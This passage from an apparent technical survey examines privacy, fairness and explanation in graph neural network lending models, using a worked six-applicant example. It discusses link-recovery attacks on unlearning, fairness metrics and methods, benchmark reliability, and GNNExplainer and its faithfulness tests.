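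Without such a proof, erasure can leave traces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to recover links that approximate methods had supposedly removed from GNNs. Their attacker has no access to the original model, but can ask the adjusted model for predictions, knows the features and part of the remaining neighbourhood of the people in question, and has a similar graph to practise on. The adjustment makes the model noticeably less confident about people near a deleted link, and the attack uses this lower confidence to find them. It then applies a separate threshold for deleted links, whose two ends look less alike than those of links still in the graph. On four real datasets, the attack identified links better than existing attacks did.

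The experiments tested the deletion of links rather than people, and the attacker had a lot of background knowledge, though a former partner or employer may well have that knowledge too. The finding is a problem for a lender that deletes a link on request and tells D it has gone, because the links people ask to delete are likely to be among the most sensitive. Retraining avoids this trace, but an attacker may still guess the link from how similar the two people are.

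### Whose consent a link needs

Bobocea and Smith start from the fact that an email thread is about everyone who took part in it, and the same is true of a payment. Node-level privacy therefore counts each link as part of both people's data. The lender can limit what its outputs reveal about either D or E without deciding who owns the payments between them, but it still has to decide whose permission it needs to use those payments.

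Suppose D agrees to the use of payment records and E refuses. If one person's consent is enough, the lender keeps the D–E link and, against E's wishes, uses E's score to judge D. If both must consent, the lender deletes the link, and E's output falls from 0.367 to 0.25. The lender refuses E a loan in either case, but in a larger graph a similar drop could lead it to deny someone a loan because they exercised a right.

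Requiring consent from both people seems fairer to E, but it also makes manipulation possible. If E and F both withhold consent for their links to D, D's output rises to 0.5 and D gets the loan. D could ask them to do so as a favour. D could remove the same two links by hiding payments, but here the lender removes them under its own privacy policy. The lender could avoid both problems by not using payment links to judge people, but it would lose whatever those links add to its predictions.

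People who never applied for a loan are in a worse position. The lender may hold records of D's payments to a landlord, who has had no chance to agree or refuse. Adding noise can keep outsiders from learning much about the landlord, which protects privacy in the sense of secrecy, but it gives the landlord no control over the records. If privacy means keeping information in the setting where people shared it, the lender has already breached it by using rent payments to assess a loan, however small ε is.

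## Fairness when predictions depend on neighbours

The lender doesn't include applicants' groups in its model's inputs, but anyone who sees the outputs can infer them. Everyone in group 1 has an output of at least 0.675, and everyone in group 2 has 0.375 or less. The credit scores alone don't separate the groups this way, because D has a higher score than C. Leaving out the sensitive attribute does little for fairness when the edges still reflect it.

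### How edges carry group membership

Six of the seven edges in the lending graph, or 86%, join people of the same group. Some real graphs are just as divided. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, built a graph of people from the knowledge base YAGO. Its homophily rate for nationality, classed as Western or non-Western, was 0.87. In one sample of the Slovak social network Pokec, the rate for region was only 0.46, so links there reveal little about where someone lives.

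When homophily is strong, each average consists mostly of scores from the person's own group. One might expect this to push the group averages apart, but in the lending graph they move slightly closer together:

| | Own scores | One round of averaging | Two rounds | Endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, group 1 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.665 | 0.53 |
| Average, group 2 | 0.367 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.53 |
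| Difference | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Approved, group 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Approved, group 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first round removes nearly all the variation within each group but barely changes the difference between the groups. C's value rises close to those of A and B, and D's falls close to those of E and F, so the cut-off of 0.5 then lies between the two groups.

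In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) compare this to heat spreading through the graph, which evens out quickly inside a triangle and slowly across a single link. If differences between groups are the slowest to disappear, the model's results will differ by group. They also note that researchers have found graphs that amplify bias and graphs that reduce it, and that nobody has yet reconciled the two findings. The table contains both effects. One or two rounds triple the gap in approvals, while endless rounds would remove it by giving everyone the same output, including E and F, who would default.

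Whether fairness is measured on outputs or decisions matters here too. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measure the difference between the groups' average outputs, because a cut-off makes decisions hard to analyse mathematically. By that measure, one round of averaging makes the lender slightly fairer (the difference falls from 0.333 to 0.322), even though it takes away group 2's only loan.

### Few connections as a disadvantage

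According to Dai and colleagues, models make more mistakes about people with few links, and some groups have fewer links than others. They give the example of older people, who are less closely connected on social networks than younger people.

One cause is that an average over fewer people is noisier. Suppose a credit score is a person's true reliability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and linked people are equally reliable. The model's output is the average of a person's score and the scores of the people they are linked to. A good borrower with a true reliability of 0.6 then has a 24% chance of an output below 0.5 with only one link, but about a 2% chance with 15 links.

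The noise also helps some bad borrowers. One with a true reliability of 0.4 and a single link has a 24% chance of getting a loan. If good and bad borrowers are equally common, the lender therefore approves half of the poorly connected group and half of the well-connected one. This satisfies demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, but violates equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among good borrowers. The lender approves 98% of good borrowers with 15 links and 76% of those with one.

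In *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, Sium, Li and Varshney criticise earlier work on individual fairness for comparing people's features but neglecting their positions in the graph. In this example, two good borrowers with identical credit scores can have very different chances of a loan only because they pay different numbers of people.

### Groups and links

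For decisions about nodes, the formula for the parity gap looks the same as for unconnected records:

$$\Delta_{SP} = \left|\frac{1}{|V_1|}\sum_{v \in V_1} \hat{y}_v - \frac{1}{|V_2|}\sum_{v \in V_2} \hat{y}_v\right|$$

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two groups, and *ŷ* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With the graph model, each *ŷ* depends on other people's records, so the gap can change even when nobody's own data has. The gap is one third when the lender uses each applicant's own score and 1 when it uses the graph model.

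Predictions about links need another definition, because each one concerns two people. Dyadic fairness means that the predicted chance of a link does not depend on whether the two belong to the same group:

$$P\big(g(u,v) \mid s(u) = s(v)\big) = P\big(g(u,v) \mid s(u) \ne s(v)\big)$$

Here *g(u,v)* is the link predictor's score for nodes *u* and *v*, and *s* is the group. Suppose a payment app suggests contacts among the six applicants and scores each pair as 1 minus the difference between their values. If the values are credit scores, same-group pairs average 0.70 and mixed pairs 0.62. If they are the graph model's outputs, the averages are 0.99 and 0.68. The gap grows from 0.08 to 0.31, and if people accept the suggestions, the next version of the graph will be even more divided.

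Dyadic fairness counts all same-group pairs together, so it can miss disparities between groups. An app that suggested every possible contact within group 1, none within group 2 and half of the mixed pairs would satisfy this definition. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) looks for definitions beyond this kind of parity, and *k-hop Fairness* (2026) extends the comparison beyond immediate neighbours.

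### Similar people, and what counts as similar

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, adapted individual fairness to graphs. They start from a matrix *S* that gives the similarity of every pair of nodes, and require the results *Y* for each pair to differ by no more than their similarity allows:

$$\lVert Y_i - Y_j\rVert^2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}}$$

The number ε sets the tolerance. Since every pair has to pass, this is hard to satisfy, so they also add up the differences into one measure of bias:

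$$\text{Bias}(Y, S) = \text{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y) = \sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,\lVert Y_i - Y_j\rVert^2$$

*L*ₛ is the Laplacian of *S*. Its diagonal contains each node's total similarity to the others, and its other entries are the negated similarities. Tr sums the diagonal of the result. The measure is the sum of squared differences in outcome between nodes, weighted by similarity.

Suppose the lender counts two applicants as similar if they share an edge:

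| Edge | Squared difference, own scores | Squared difference, graph model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.01 | 0 |
| A–C | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| B–C | 0.16 | 0.0006 |
| C–D | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| D–E | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| D–F | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| E–F | 0.01 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.72 | 0.09 |

By this measure, the graph model is about eight times as fair as the model that ignores the graph, although it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The result is unsurprising because averaging over neighbours makes them alike, which the measure rewards. Only C–D, the edge between the groups, gets worse.

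The lender could instead count two applicants as similar if their credit scores differ by at most 0.2. The similar pairs are then A–B, B–D, C–D, C–E, C–F and E–F. The sum is 0.15 for own scores and 0.39 for the graph model, so the comparison reverses even though the model and the formula stay the same.

| Measure | Own scores | Graph model | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap in approvals | 0.33 | 1 | Own scores |
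| Approval gap among people who would repay | 0.33, against group 1 | 1, against group 2 | Own scores |
| Dyadic gap | 0.08 | 0.31 | Own scores |
| Individual bias, similar means linked | 0.72 | 0.09 | Graph model |
| Individual bias, similar means close in score | 0.15 | 0.39 | Own scores |

The guidelines' requirement that "unfair bias must be avoided" is compatible with all of these rows, so a lender that wanted to keep its graph model could honestly report the fourth. Its best defence would be that linked people are alike in the ways that matter for a loan, which D disputes. Kang and colleagues accept any similarity measure as an input and acknowledge that choosing one may take expert knowledge of legal, ethical or social concerns. The choice determines the result here, so a specification should state the measure and the reason for it.

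The sum can also fall without any change in treatment. If the lender moved every credit score halfway towards 0.5, it would make the same six decisions, but the bias across edges would drop from 0.72 to 0.18.

### If the neighbours had belonged to another group

The first graph versions of counterfactual fairness tested whether a prediction stayed the same when one person's group was changed and everything else was left as it was. The lending model always passes this test because group is not one of its inputs.

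Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this misses two things: the neighbours' groups can affect the result, and a person's group can affect their other features and their links. Their own example is a bank whose decision depends on the race of an applicant's close contacts. They require that

$$P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow s'} \mid X, A\big) = P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow s''} \mid X, A\big)$$

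for every node *i* and any two ways, *s'* and *s''*, of assigning all the nodes to groups. *Z*ᵢ is the model's representation of node *i*, *X* the features and *A* the edges. As in the ordinary definition, everything that the groups influence changes with them. (*S* here stands for the groups, not for similarity.)

Suppose again that past discrimination lowered every score in group 2 by 0.2. If only D had belonged to group 1, D's score would have been 0.8 and D's output 0.425, which is still a refusal. If E and F had also belonged to group 1, their scores would have been 0.5 and 0.4, and D's output would have been (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4)/4 = 0.525, which is an approval. D is therefore refused the loan partly because of discrimination against E and F, and a test that changes only D's group can't detect this.

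This definition comes closest to D's complaint, but it is the hardest to check. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the calculation keeps D's links as they are, although D might have had different friends if D had been in group 1. Ma and colleagues train a second network to generate the alternative versions of each neighbourhood, then train the main model to give similar representations for all of them. They report better counterfactual fairness than earlier methods at similar accuracy. Their generator relies on a simple causal diagram in which nothing influences the sensitive attribute, and a lender would have to defend that diagram before using the result.

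### Changing the graph, the training or the outputs

Developers can intervene at any of three stages. FairDrop changes the graph before training by deleting edges at random, with a higher chance of deleting those between people of the same group, so that averages mix the groups more. In the lending graph it might delete D–E and D–F, the same two edges that D could hide to cheat the lender. D's output would rise to 0.5 and the parity gap would shrink from 1 to two thirds.

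FairGNN changes the training. It pits the model against a second network, the adversary:

1. The model turns each person's data and neighbourhood into a representation and predicts the label from it.
2. The adversary tries to guess the person's group from the representation.
3. The model adjusts its weights to predict the label well and make the adversary fail. The adversary adjusts its own weights to guess better.
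4. They repeat this until, ideally, the representation carries no information about the group.

In the notation of Dai and colleagues, with θ for the weights of the model (*E*) and the adversary (*A*), the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_E}\max_{\theta_A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where the first term is the model's prediction error, the second is the adversary's error, and β sets how much fairness counts. An adversary could identify all six applicants' groups from the lending model's current outputs. To defeat it, the lender's model would have to let the two groups' outputs overlap.

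The table gives results for both methods from two benchmarks, one by Sasaki and the other from *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). Each row compares results with those of an ordinary GCN, and the parity gap is in percentage points.

| Method and dataset | Accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FairDrop, YAGO | 69.9% → 61.6% | 24.4 → 12.5 |
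| FairDrop, Credit | 78.2% → 78.0% | 3.8 → 1.4 |
| FairDrop, Pokec-z | 68.6% → 68.8% | 7.1 → 10.6 |
| FairGNN, artificial graph | 79.0% → 74.7% | 22.0 → 1.2 |
| FairGNN, revised Credit | 82.6% → 79.0% | 16.9 → 6.8 |
| FairGNN, revised Bail | 92.2% → 91.6% | 10.0 → 9.3 |

FairGNN nearly closed the gap on the artificial graph but lowered accuracy by about four points, and it barely changed the gap on Bail. FairDrop widened the gap on Pokec-z. Good published results don't guarantee that a method will work on a lender's own graph.

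The third option is to correct the outputs afterwards. Kang and colleagues minimise the squared change in the outputs plus α times the bias, so the new outputs stay close to the original ones but are less biased. The solution is a formula, so the lender doesn't need to retrain the model. Suppose the lender decides that C and D are similar and makes no claim about other pairs. With α = 1, their outputs move from 0.675 and 0.375 to 0.575 and 0.475, and D still misses the cut-off. With α = 3, they become 0.546 and 0.504, and both get loans. The method needs no data on groups, but someone has to justify the similarity and the value of α. If the lender used the edges as its measure of similarity, the correction would amount to more averaging over neighbours.

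Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, tested the same penalty during training instead of afterwards. On data about credit card users, it cut the individual bias from about 13,000 to 52 without worsening the model's ranking of people. On a large network of researchers, it cut the bias by more than 99%, but the chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 88% to 74%. Some of these reductions may come from squeezing all the outputs together, as in the halfway example, which lowers the bias without changing the ranking.

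### Weak datasets and unstable results

Much of the evidence for fair graph methods comes from three datasets, German, Bail and Credit, that were originally tables. Researchers turned them into graphs by linking people with similar records. The edges therefore mostly repeat what the features already contain, and Qian and colleagues found that a plain neural network without the edges did about as well or better:

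| Dataset | Accuracy, no edges | Accuracy, GCN | Parity gap, no edges | Parity gap, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 |

On Bail and Credit, ignoring the graph also gave better accuracy and parity than FairGNN. A developer who compared FairGNN only with a GCN would have reported progress on Credit and missed that the simplest remedy worked better. Before spending money on a fairness method, the lender should likewise check how well borrowers' own scores predict repayment without the payment links.

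Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets in which the edges do help. On all seven, the GCN was more accurate than the network without edges and had a larger parity gap. However, they designed or selected the data to have both properties, and made three of the datasets by adding and deleting edges in the old ones. The results show that useful edges can also increase bias, but not how often this happens in real lending.

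One of the new datasets also shows that a parity gap can be misleading. The task is to use tweets and follower links to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. The GCN is right 95% of the time and has a parity gap of 81 points. But about 92% of the athletes in one racial group play one of the sports, compared with 7% in the other, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of about 86 points. A perfect model would have an equal opportunity gap of zero. The GCN's is 3.5 points, which is smaller than that of the network without edges.

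The opposite happens in Sasaki's Wikidata graph, where the task is to identify politicians and the sensitive attribute is gender. The ordinary GCN has a parity gap of only 2 points, but it is only 67% accurate, about the same as labelling everyone a politician. The FairSIN method raises accuracy to 73% and widens the gap to 21 points. Sasaki counts such cases as fairness methods that worsen fairness. That is true by this metric, but the original model looked fair mainly because it had learned so little.

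Small decisions about training can change the results as much as the choice of fairness method. A network passes through many versions as it trains, and developers use different rules to select which one to keep. Qian and colleagues ran one fairness method on the German dataset with three selection rules and got parity gaps of 2.6, 8.2 and 5.6 points. In Sasaki's knowledge graphs, the rule for when to stop training explained about as much of the variation in fairness as the choice of fairness method. Such differences may partly explain why FairGNN's parity gap on German is 1.8 points in Qian and colleagues' benchmark and 14.2 in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. A specification should fix the selection rule before anyone sees the test results.

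Dong and colleagues compared ten methods on seven datasets and concluded that hardly any could do well on every fairness metric. The two methods with the smallest parity gaps learn only from the edges, ignoring people's features, and tend to predict less accurately. Two others, which edit the data or the graph, ran out of memory on four of the seven datasets, the largest of which has about 130,000 nodes, far fewer than the number of customers at a large bank.

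### When the lender doesn't know the groups

Nearly all the group methods need data on group membership, and Dai and colleagues point out that developers often can't collect it. Even public data has large gaps. Of the 152,035 people in Sasaki's graph from the knowledge base DBpedia, only about 2% have both a known group and a known label.

FairGNN estimates the missing group labels with another graph network. In the lending graph, a majority vote among neighbours would identify everyone's group correctly. But the estimate depends on homophily, so it will be least reliable for people with few links or links to more than one group. Estimating group labels this way also means that the lender infers people's ethnicity or religion from their payments, which the EU's expert group listed as a privacy concern.

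Errors in the estimates of group membership usually make a model look fairer than it is. If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the lender assigns 10% of each group to the other, the measured rates become 58% and 42%, so a gap of 20 points appears as 16. If the lender misassigns 30% of each group, the gap appears as 8. The lender should check the estimates against a sample of people who have volunteered the information, and report the error rate alongside the gap.

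### Procedural fairness and participation

All these definitions concern results. The EU guidelines also ask for procedural fairness and for the involvement of the people a system affects. Zhang and colleagues mention "procedural and substantive standards" in their account of accountability, but they mean procedures for developers, such as documenting each stage of development.

Some graph research could still help D prepare a complaint. Dai and colleagues describe REFEREE, a method that searches a person's neighbourhood for the edges that contribute most to the difference between the groups' predictions. Another method, BIND, estimates how much each person in the training data adds to the model's bias. With results like these, D could argue not only that the model is unfair but that particular links cause the disparity and have nothing to do with repayment. But the lender would have to run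 the analysis and hand over the results.

Because InFoRM works with any similarity matrix, applicants, loan officers and consumer groups could participate by deciding which people a lender ought to treat alike. 10,000 customers form about 50 million pairs, too many to judge individually, but the participants could agree on rules, for example that people with similar incomes and repayment records count as similar regardless of whom they pay. The lender could then calculate the bias from those rules. C and D would make a good test case for such a panel, because the lender's two similarity measures both count them as a similar pair but lead to different conclusions about which model treats them better overall.

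## Explanation and accountability for graph models

To challenge the refusal, D needs several things from the lender. People often call all of them "transparency" or "accountability", but they are different:

| | What it means in D's case |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The lender tells D that it uses a model and that payment links count |
| Explanation | The lender shows which scores and links produced 0.375 |
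| Auditability | An outsider can repeat the calculation from the lender's records |
| Responsibility | A particular person or company has to answer for the decision |
| Redress | The lender corrects its mistake, decides again and makes up for any harm |

A lender can provide some of these without the others. It could explain D's output precisely but employ nobody with the power to correct a false payment link. Or it could employ such a person but keep no copy of the edges, so nobody could find out what went wrong. Graph researchers have worked a great deal on explanation, a little on auditability, and hardly at all on responsibility or redress.

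### Six senses of accountability

Suppose D has never paid F. D made regular payments to A, and a clerk at the company that supplies the payment records entered them under F's name. Zhang and colleagues list six meanings that researchers have given to accountability, and each would require something different after this mistake:

| Sense | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Detection | The lender has a way to notice that the link is false |
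| Evidence | It can prove this to a third party, such as a regulator |
| Identification | It can trace the false link to the clerk's entry |
| Answerability | Someone has to explain the mistake to D and put it right |
| Blame | Someone works out whether the clerk, the supplier or the software was at fault |
| Punishment | Whoever was at fault faces a penalty |

They turn these into three objectives for developers, partly following the European Commission's guidelines:

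1. Assess and certify the system throughout its development, so that people can detect violations and trace them to somebody (detection, identification and blame).
2. Make the system auditable, for example with event logs that outsiders can read (evidence).
3. Make the system understandable enough for people to adjust it, repair it and impose penalties (answerability and punishment).

Most technical work reportedly serves only the objective of assessment and certification. It consists of benchmarks, which compare how well models perform on standard datasets, and integrity checks, which show whether someone has tampered with a model or its training.

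A simple integrity check uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so if the model in use has the same hash as the model the lender tested, nobody has altered it. Developers can also prepare a few inputs whose answers would change if the model were altered even slightly. To check the training, a developer saves versions of the model along the way, and a verifier tests whether each version could have led to the next. Researchers designed most of these methods for ordinary neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues expect them to work for GNNs with little change. Similar checks of ownership protect the lender's property, though they do not help D. A developer can train a model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, and a stolen copy will then give the same odd answers.

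A hash of the edge list would reveal that someone had secretly deleted D–F last night, but not the clerk's mistake, because the false edge was already in the list when the lender calculated the hash. Zhang and colleagues leave the integrity of graph data to future research.

The EU guidelines divide accountability into four parts: auditability, reporting of harm, recorded trade-offs and redress. Benchmarks and integrity checks cover some of auditability and none of the other three. They let the lender show an assessor that it ran the model it had tested and that the model was accurate on average. Even if D accepted both points, D would still have no way to get the link corrected. These methods also don't find false edges, which is a computer science problem even if running a complaints office is not.

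### How reliable the benchmarks are

Even the evidence about average accuracy is weaker than it looks. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) compared four prominent GNNs that researchers had usually tested on the same datasets with the same split into training and test nodes. The ranking of the models changed dramatically with other splits. Simpler models could also beat more sophisticated ones when all were tuned equally carefully.

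Similar problems remained seven years later. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that poor benchmarks will make graph learning irrelevant, and they support this with several experiments:

- **Meaningless edges.** They replaced the bonds in three collections of molecules with a fixed, regular pattern of links that has nothing to do with chemistry. In five of nine comparisons, the model did as well or better with the meaningless links.
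- **A neglected baseline.** On a large molecular dataset, researchers had for years compared new models with an old result for a simple GNN, an error of 0.1195. A larger and better-tuned version of the same GNN had an error of 0.0913, more than 20% lower. The newer models, which researchers had presented as a big advance, had errors between 0.083 and 0.091.
- **Unexamined additions.** On a dataset called Roman-Empire, a GCN scored 73.7 with some extra layers that an earlier benchmark had added, but only 44.4 without them.

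Each result in the experiment with meaningless edges is an average of only three runs. In one case the standard deviation was 12 points, so some of the ties may be noise.

Evidence from the wider literature supports this. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. About 67% of the papers he analysed gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. A paper that compares many methods can easily include one such score, and the software may have combined results from slightly different tests. But the differences were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best known result. Among papers that used the small Cornell dataset, 57% reported no graph method as good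 as the best known neural network that doesn't use edges.

Graph models can be useful even when their benchmarks are bad. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues credit GNNs with helping to discover new antibiotics and improve weather forecasts, and when they retuned a baseline, they found that an old model was better than people thought. Benchmarks can also improve. Ritzert found fewer outdated comparisons for a collection of datasets that already had a public leaderboard.

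This defends graph learning better than it defends the lender, because good results on molecules or citations don't assure the lender that the model works on loans. A more relevant test would use the lender's own past loans to compare three versions of the model: one with the real payment links, one with no links and one with random links. If the real links don't improve the predictions, the lender can't give D a good reason for counting F's score.

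### Dividing up D's output

In the lending model, D's output of 0.375 is the sum of four parts: 0.6/4 = 0.15 from D's own score, 0.10 from C's, 0.075 from E's and 0.05 from F's. These parts fully account for the output, but they explain the refusal poorly because they make F, who has the lowest score, look the least important.

The lender could instead measure each score from the cut-off of 0.5, or delete one link at a time:

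| Person | Score | Part of the output | Part measured from the cut-off | D's output without the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.15 | +0.025 | |
| C | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.367 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.075 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.433 |
| Total | | 0.375 | −0.125 | |

Relative to the cut-off, F's score counted most against D, and only D's own score counted in its favor. The effect of C depends on how it is measured. C's score added 0.10 to the total and is below the cut-off, but D would do slightly worse without the link to C because the other three scores have a lower average. The lender could defend any of these statements as correct arithmetic.

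The most useful explanation for D is probably a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. If the links to E and F had both been removed, D would have reached 0.5 and got the loan. Removing only one link would not have been enough, so a method that tests one link at a time would miss this explanation.

### GNNExplainer

A trained GNN with several layers has no such simple sum. Researchers therefore search for a small part of the graph, and sometimes a few features, that accounts for most of the prediction. The best-known method comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. It looks for the subgraph *G*ₛ, with features *X*ₛ, that has the most mutual information with the prediction *Y*:

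$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H(Y)* is constant because the trained model is fixed, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model's prediction least uncertain. A size limit keeps the method from returning the whole graph.

Trying every subgraph is impossible on all but tiny graphs, since 100 edges already have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. GNNExplainer approximates the search:

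1. Take all the nodes and edges that can affect the prediction.
2. Give each edge an adjustable number and convert it to a weight between 0 and 1. The full set of weights is the mask.
3. Run the trained model on the weighted graph and note the probability of the original prediction.
4. Adjust the mask to raise that probability, with a penalty for keeping many edges and another for weights that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1. The model itself doesn't change.
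5. Repeat, then discard the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 minimise

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\ X\big)$$

plus the penalties. Here Φ is the trained model, *y* its original prediction, *A* the table of edges and *M* the adjustable numbers. The function σ converts these to weights, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its weight. A second mask can select features in a similar way.

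D has only three links, so the search is easy to do by hand. Suppose a lower output means a more confident refusal. The result then depends on how the method discards links. It can delete a link, so the average covers fewer people, or set the neighbour's contribution to zero but still count the neighbour in the average.

| Links kept | Output if the others are deleted | Output if the others are silenced |
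|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C and E | 0.433 | 0.325 |
| C and F | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| E and F | 0.367 | 0.275 |
| All three | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With deletion, the best explanation is the pair of links to E and F, as one would hope. With silencing, the best explanation contains no links, because the model treats every silenced neighbour as someone with a credit score of zero. A lender that used silencing could cite a respected method to tell D that the payments had nothing to do with the refusal.

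### Why deleting edges can mislead

Researchers usually test explanations with two fidelity measures, which the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines. If *P* is the probability of the original prediction, then

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = P(G) - P(G \setminus G_S) \qquad\qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = P(G) - P(G_S)$$

Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction weakens when the tester removes the explanation, and Fidelity− measures how much it weakens when the tester keeps only the explanation. A good explanation should have high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity−.

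Again, "remove" can mean either deleting links or silencing them. When an explanation attributes the refusal to E and F, deleting those links raises D's output to 0.50 and reverses the decision, so the explanation looks excellent, whereas silencing them lowers the output to 0.25 and makes the refusal firmer, so the same explanation looks worthless.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show that the choice between deleting and silencing an edge also matters for trained networks. They ranked edges by importance in two ways, one designed for deletion and one for silencing, and tested both rankings by both methods. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model, how the rankings compared depended on the test. In nine, each ranking did better on the test that matched its design. The two tests agree if a network adds up messages with fixed weights, but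 not if it averages them, as the lending model does. The experiments concerned whole graphs, such as molecules, not single nodes like D.

Di Mauro and colleagues do not call either test the correct one. Deletion better fits D's question, which is whether the lender would have approved the loan without those payments. A specification should state which test the lender uses.

Deletion can also change a prediction because the reduced graph is unfamiliar to the model, rather than because the missing parts were important. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an explanation of a molecule may contain only two bonds, and the model has never seen a molecule that small. According to *GInX-Eval* (2023), the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because edges are discrete. The paper's remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced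 graphs, which makes them less unfamiliar, but the retrained model is no longer the one that made the decision. Other researchers remove random subsets of edges so that each deletion changes the graph less.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

Some GNNs produce their own explanations. One part of the network selects a subgraph, and another part makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how these explanations can fail to reflect what the prediction is based on, even though the design seems to rule this out.

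In the simplest example, the task is to tell whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The part of the model that selects the explanation counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on the green node if there are more red ones and the violet node if there are more blue ones. The other part predicts the majority color from the node it receives. The predictions are all correct, but the explanations contain no red or blue nodes.

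A lender could do the same with two items that appear on every application, such as the date and the postcode. The explanation for each refusal would list "date" as the reason, while the model used the neighbours' scores. Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four datasets to produce such false explanations. The explanations closely matched the planted ones in 11 of the 12 cases, and accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points. This method requires control over the training, which a lender has.

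They then checked how many of these false explanations each metric would reject:

| Test | Molecules | Coloured nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | 4–5% | 15–27% |
| Fidelity− | 21–70% | 12–32% |
| Swap everything outside the explanation for part of another graph | 99% | 0–3% |
| Azzolin and colleagues' new test | 94–97% | 48–49% |

The new test adds other parts of the graph back to the explanation in many combinations. If the prediction changes, the explanation left out something important. This was the most consistent test, though it still missed about half of the false explanations of the coloured graphs, and it can reject true ones. False explanations also arose without manipulation. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one ordinary network was 87% accurate, but its explanations identified background pixels as the basis for its predictions. The new test rejected 99.5% of them.

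Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a single good fidelity score as proof that an explanation is faithful.

### Whether explanations are stable and understandable

D would also expect to get the same explanation each time. GNNExplainer starts from random numbers, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same graph often gave only weakly related rankings. Even 1,600 rounds of adjustment did not reliably stabilize the rankings. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods, concludes that users must run GNNExplainer several times before relying on it.

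The same comparison overturns an early argument for the method. Ying and colleagues had argued that gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each input, are unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent. In the 2026 tests, two gradient methods did best at finding the smallest set of elements that brings a prediction to the point of changing. Both also give the same answer every time.

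Some instability may come from the models and not from the explainer. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained networks to tell apart two types of random graph that differ greatly in how many links their nodes have. The networks classified every graph correctly, but the features that GNNExplainer marked as important varied with the type of network, its settings and the random seed, and often weren't the ones that theory predicts. Two networks can reach the right answer using different features, so both explanations might be faithful. Even then, D would hear a different reason after each retraining although the decision stayed the same.

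Researchers have rarely tested explanations on people in D's position. All 20 evaluators of *GraphXAIN* (2024), a method that turns graph explanations into short narratives, were researchers or practitioners in machine learning and data science. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (2024), participants found explanations about features clearer than those about edges. If borrowers are like those participants, D will most easily understand an explanation about D's own score, which was good enough for a loan.

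### Who answers for a wrong edge

An explanation that names the link to F at least lets D reply that there were no such payments. Someone then has to deal with the complaint, and several people could have caused the problem:

| What is wrong with D–F | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A clerk entered payments to A under F's name | The data supplier |
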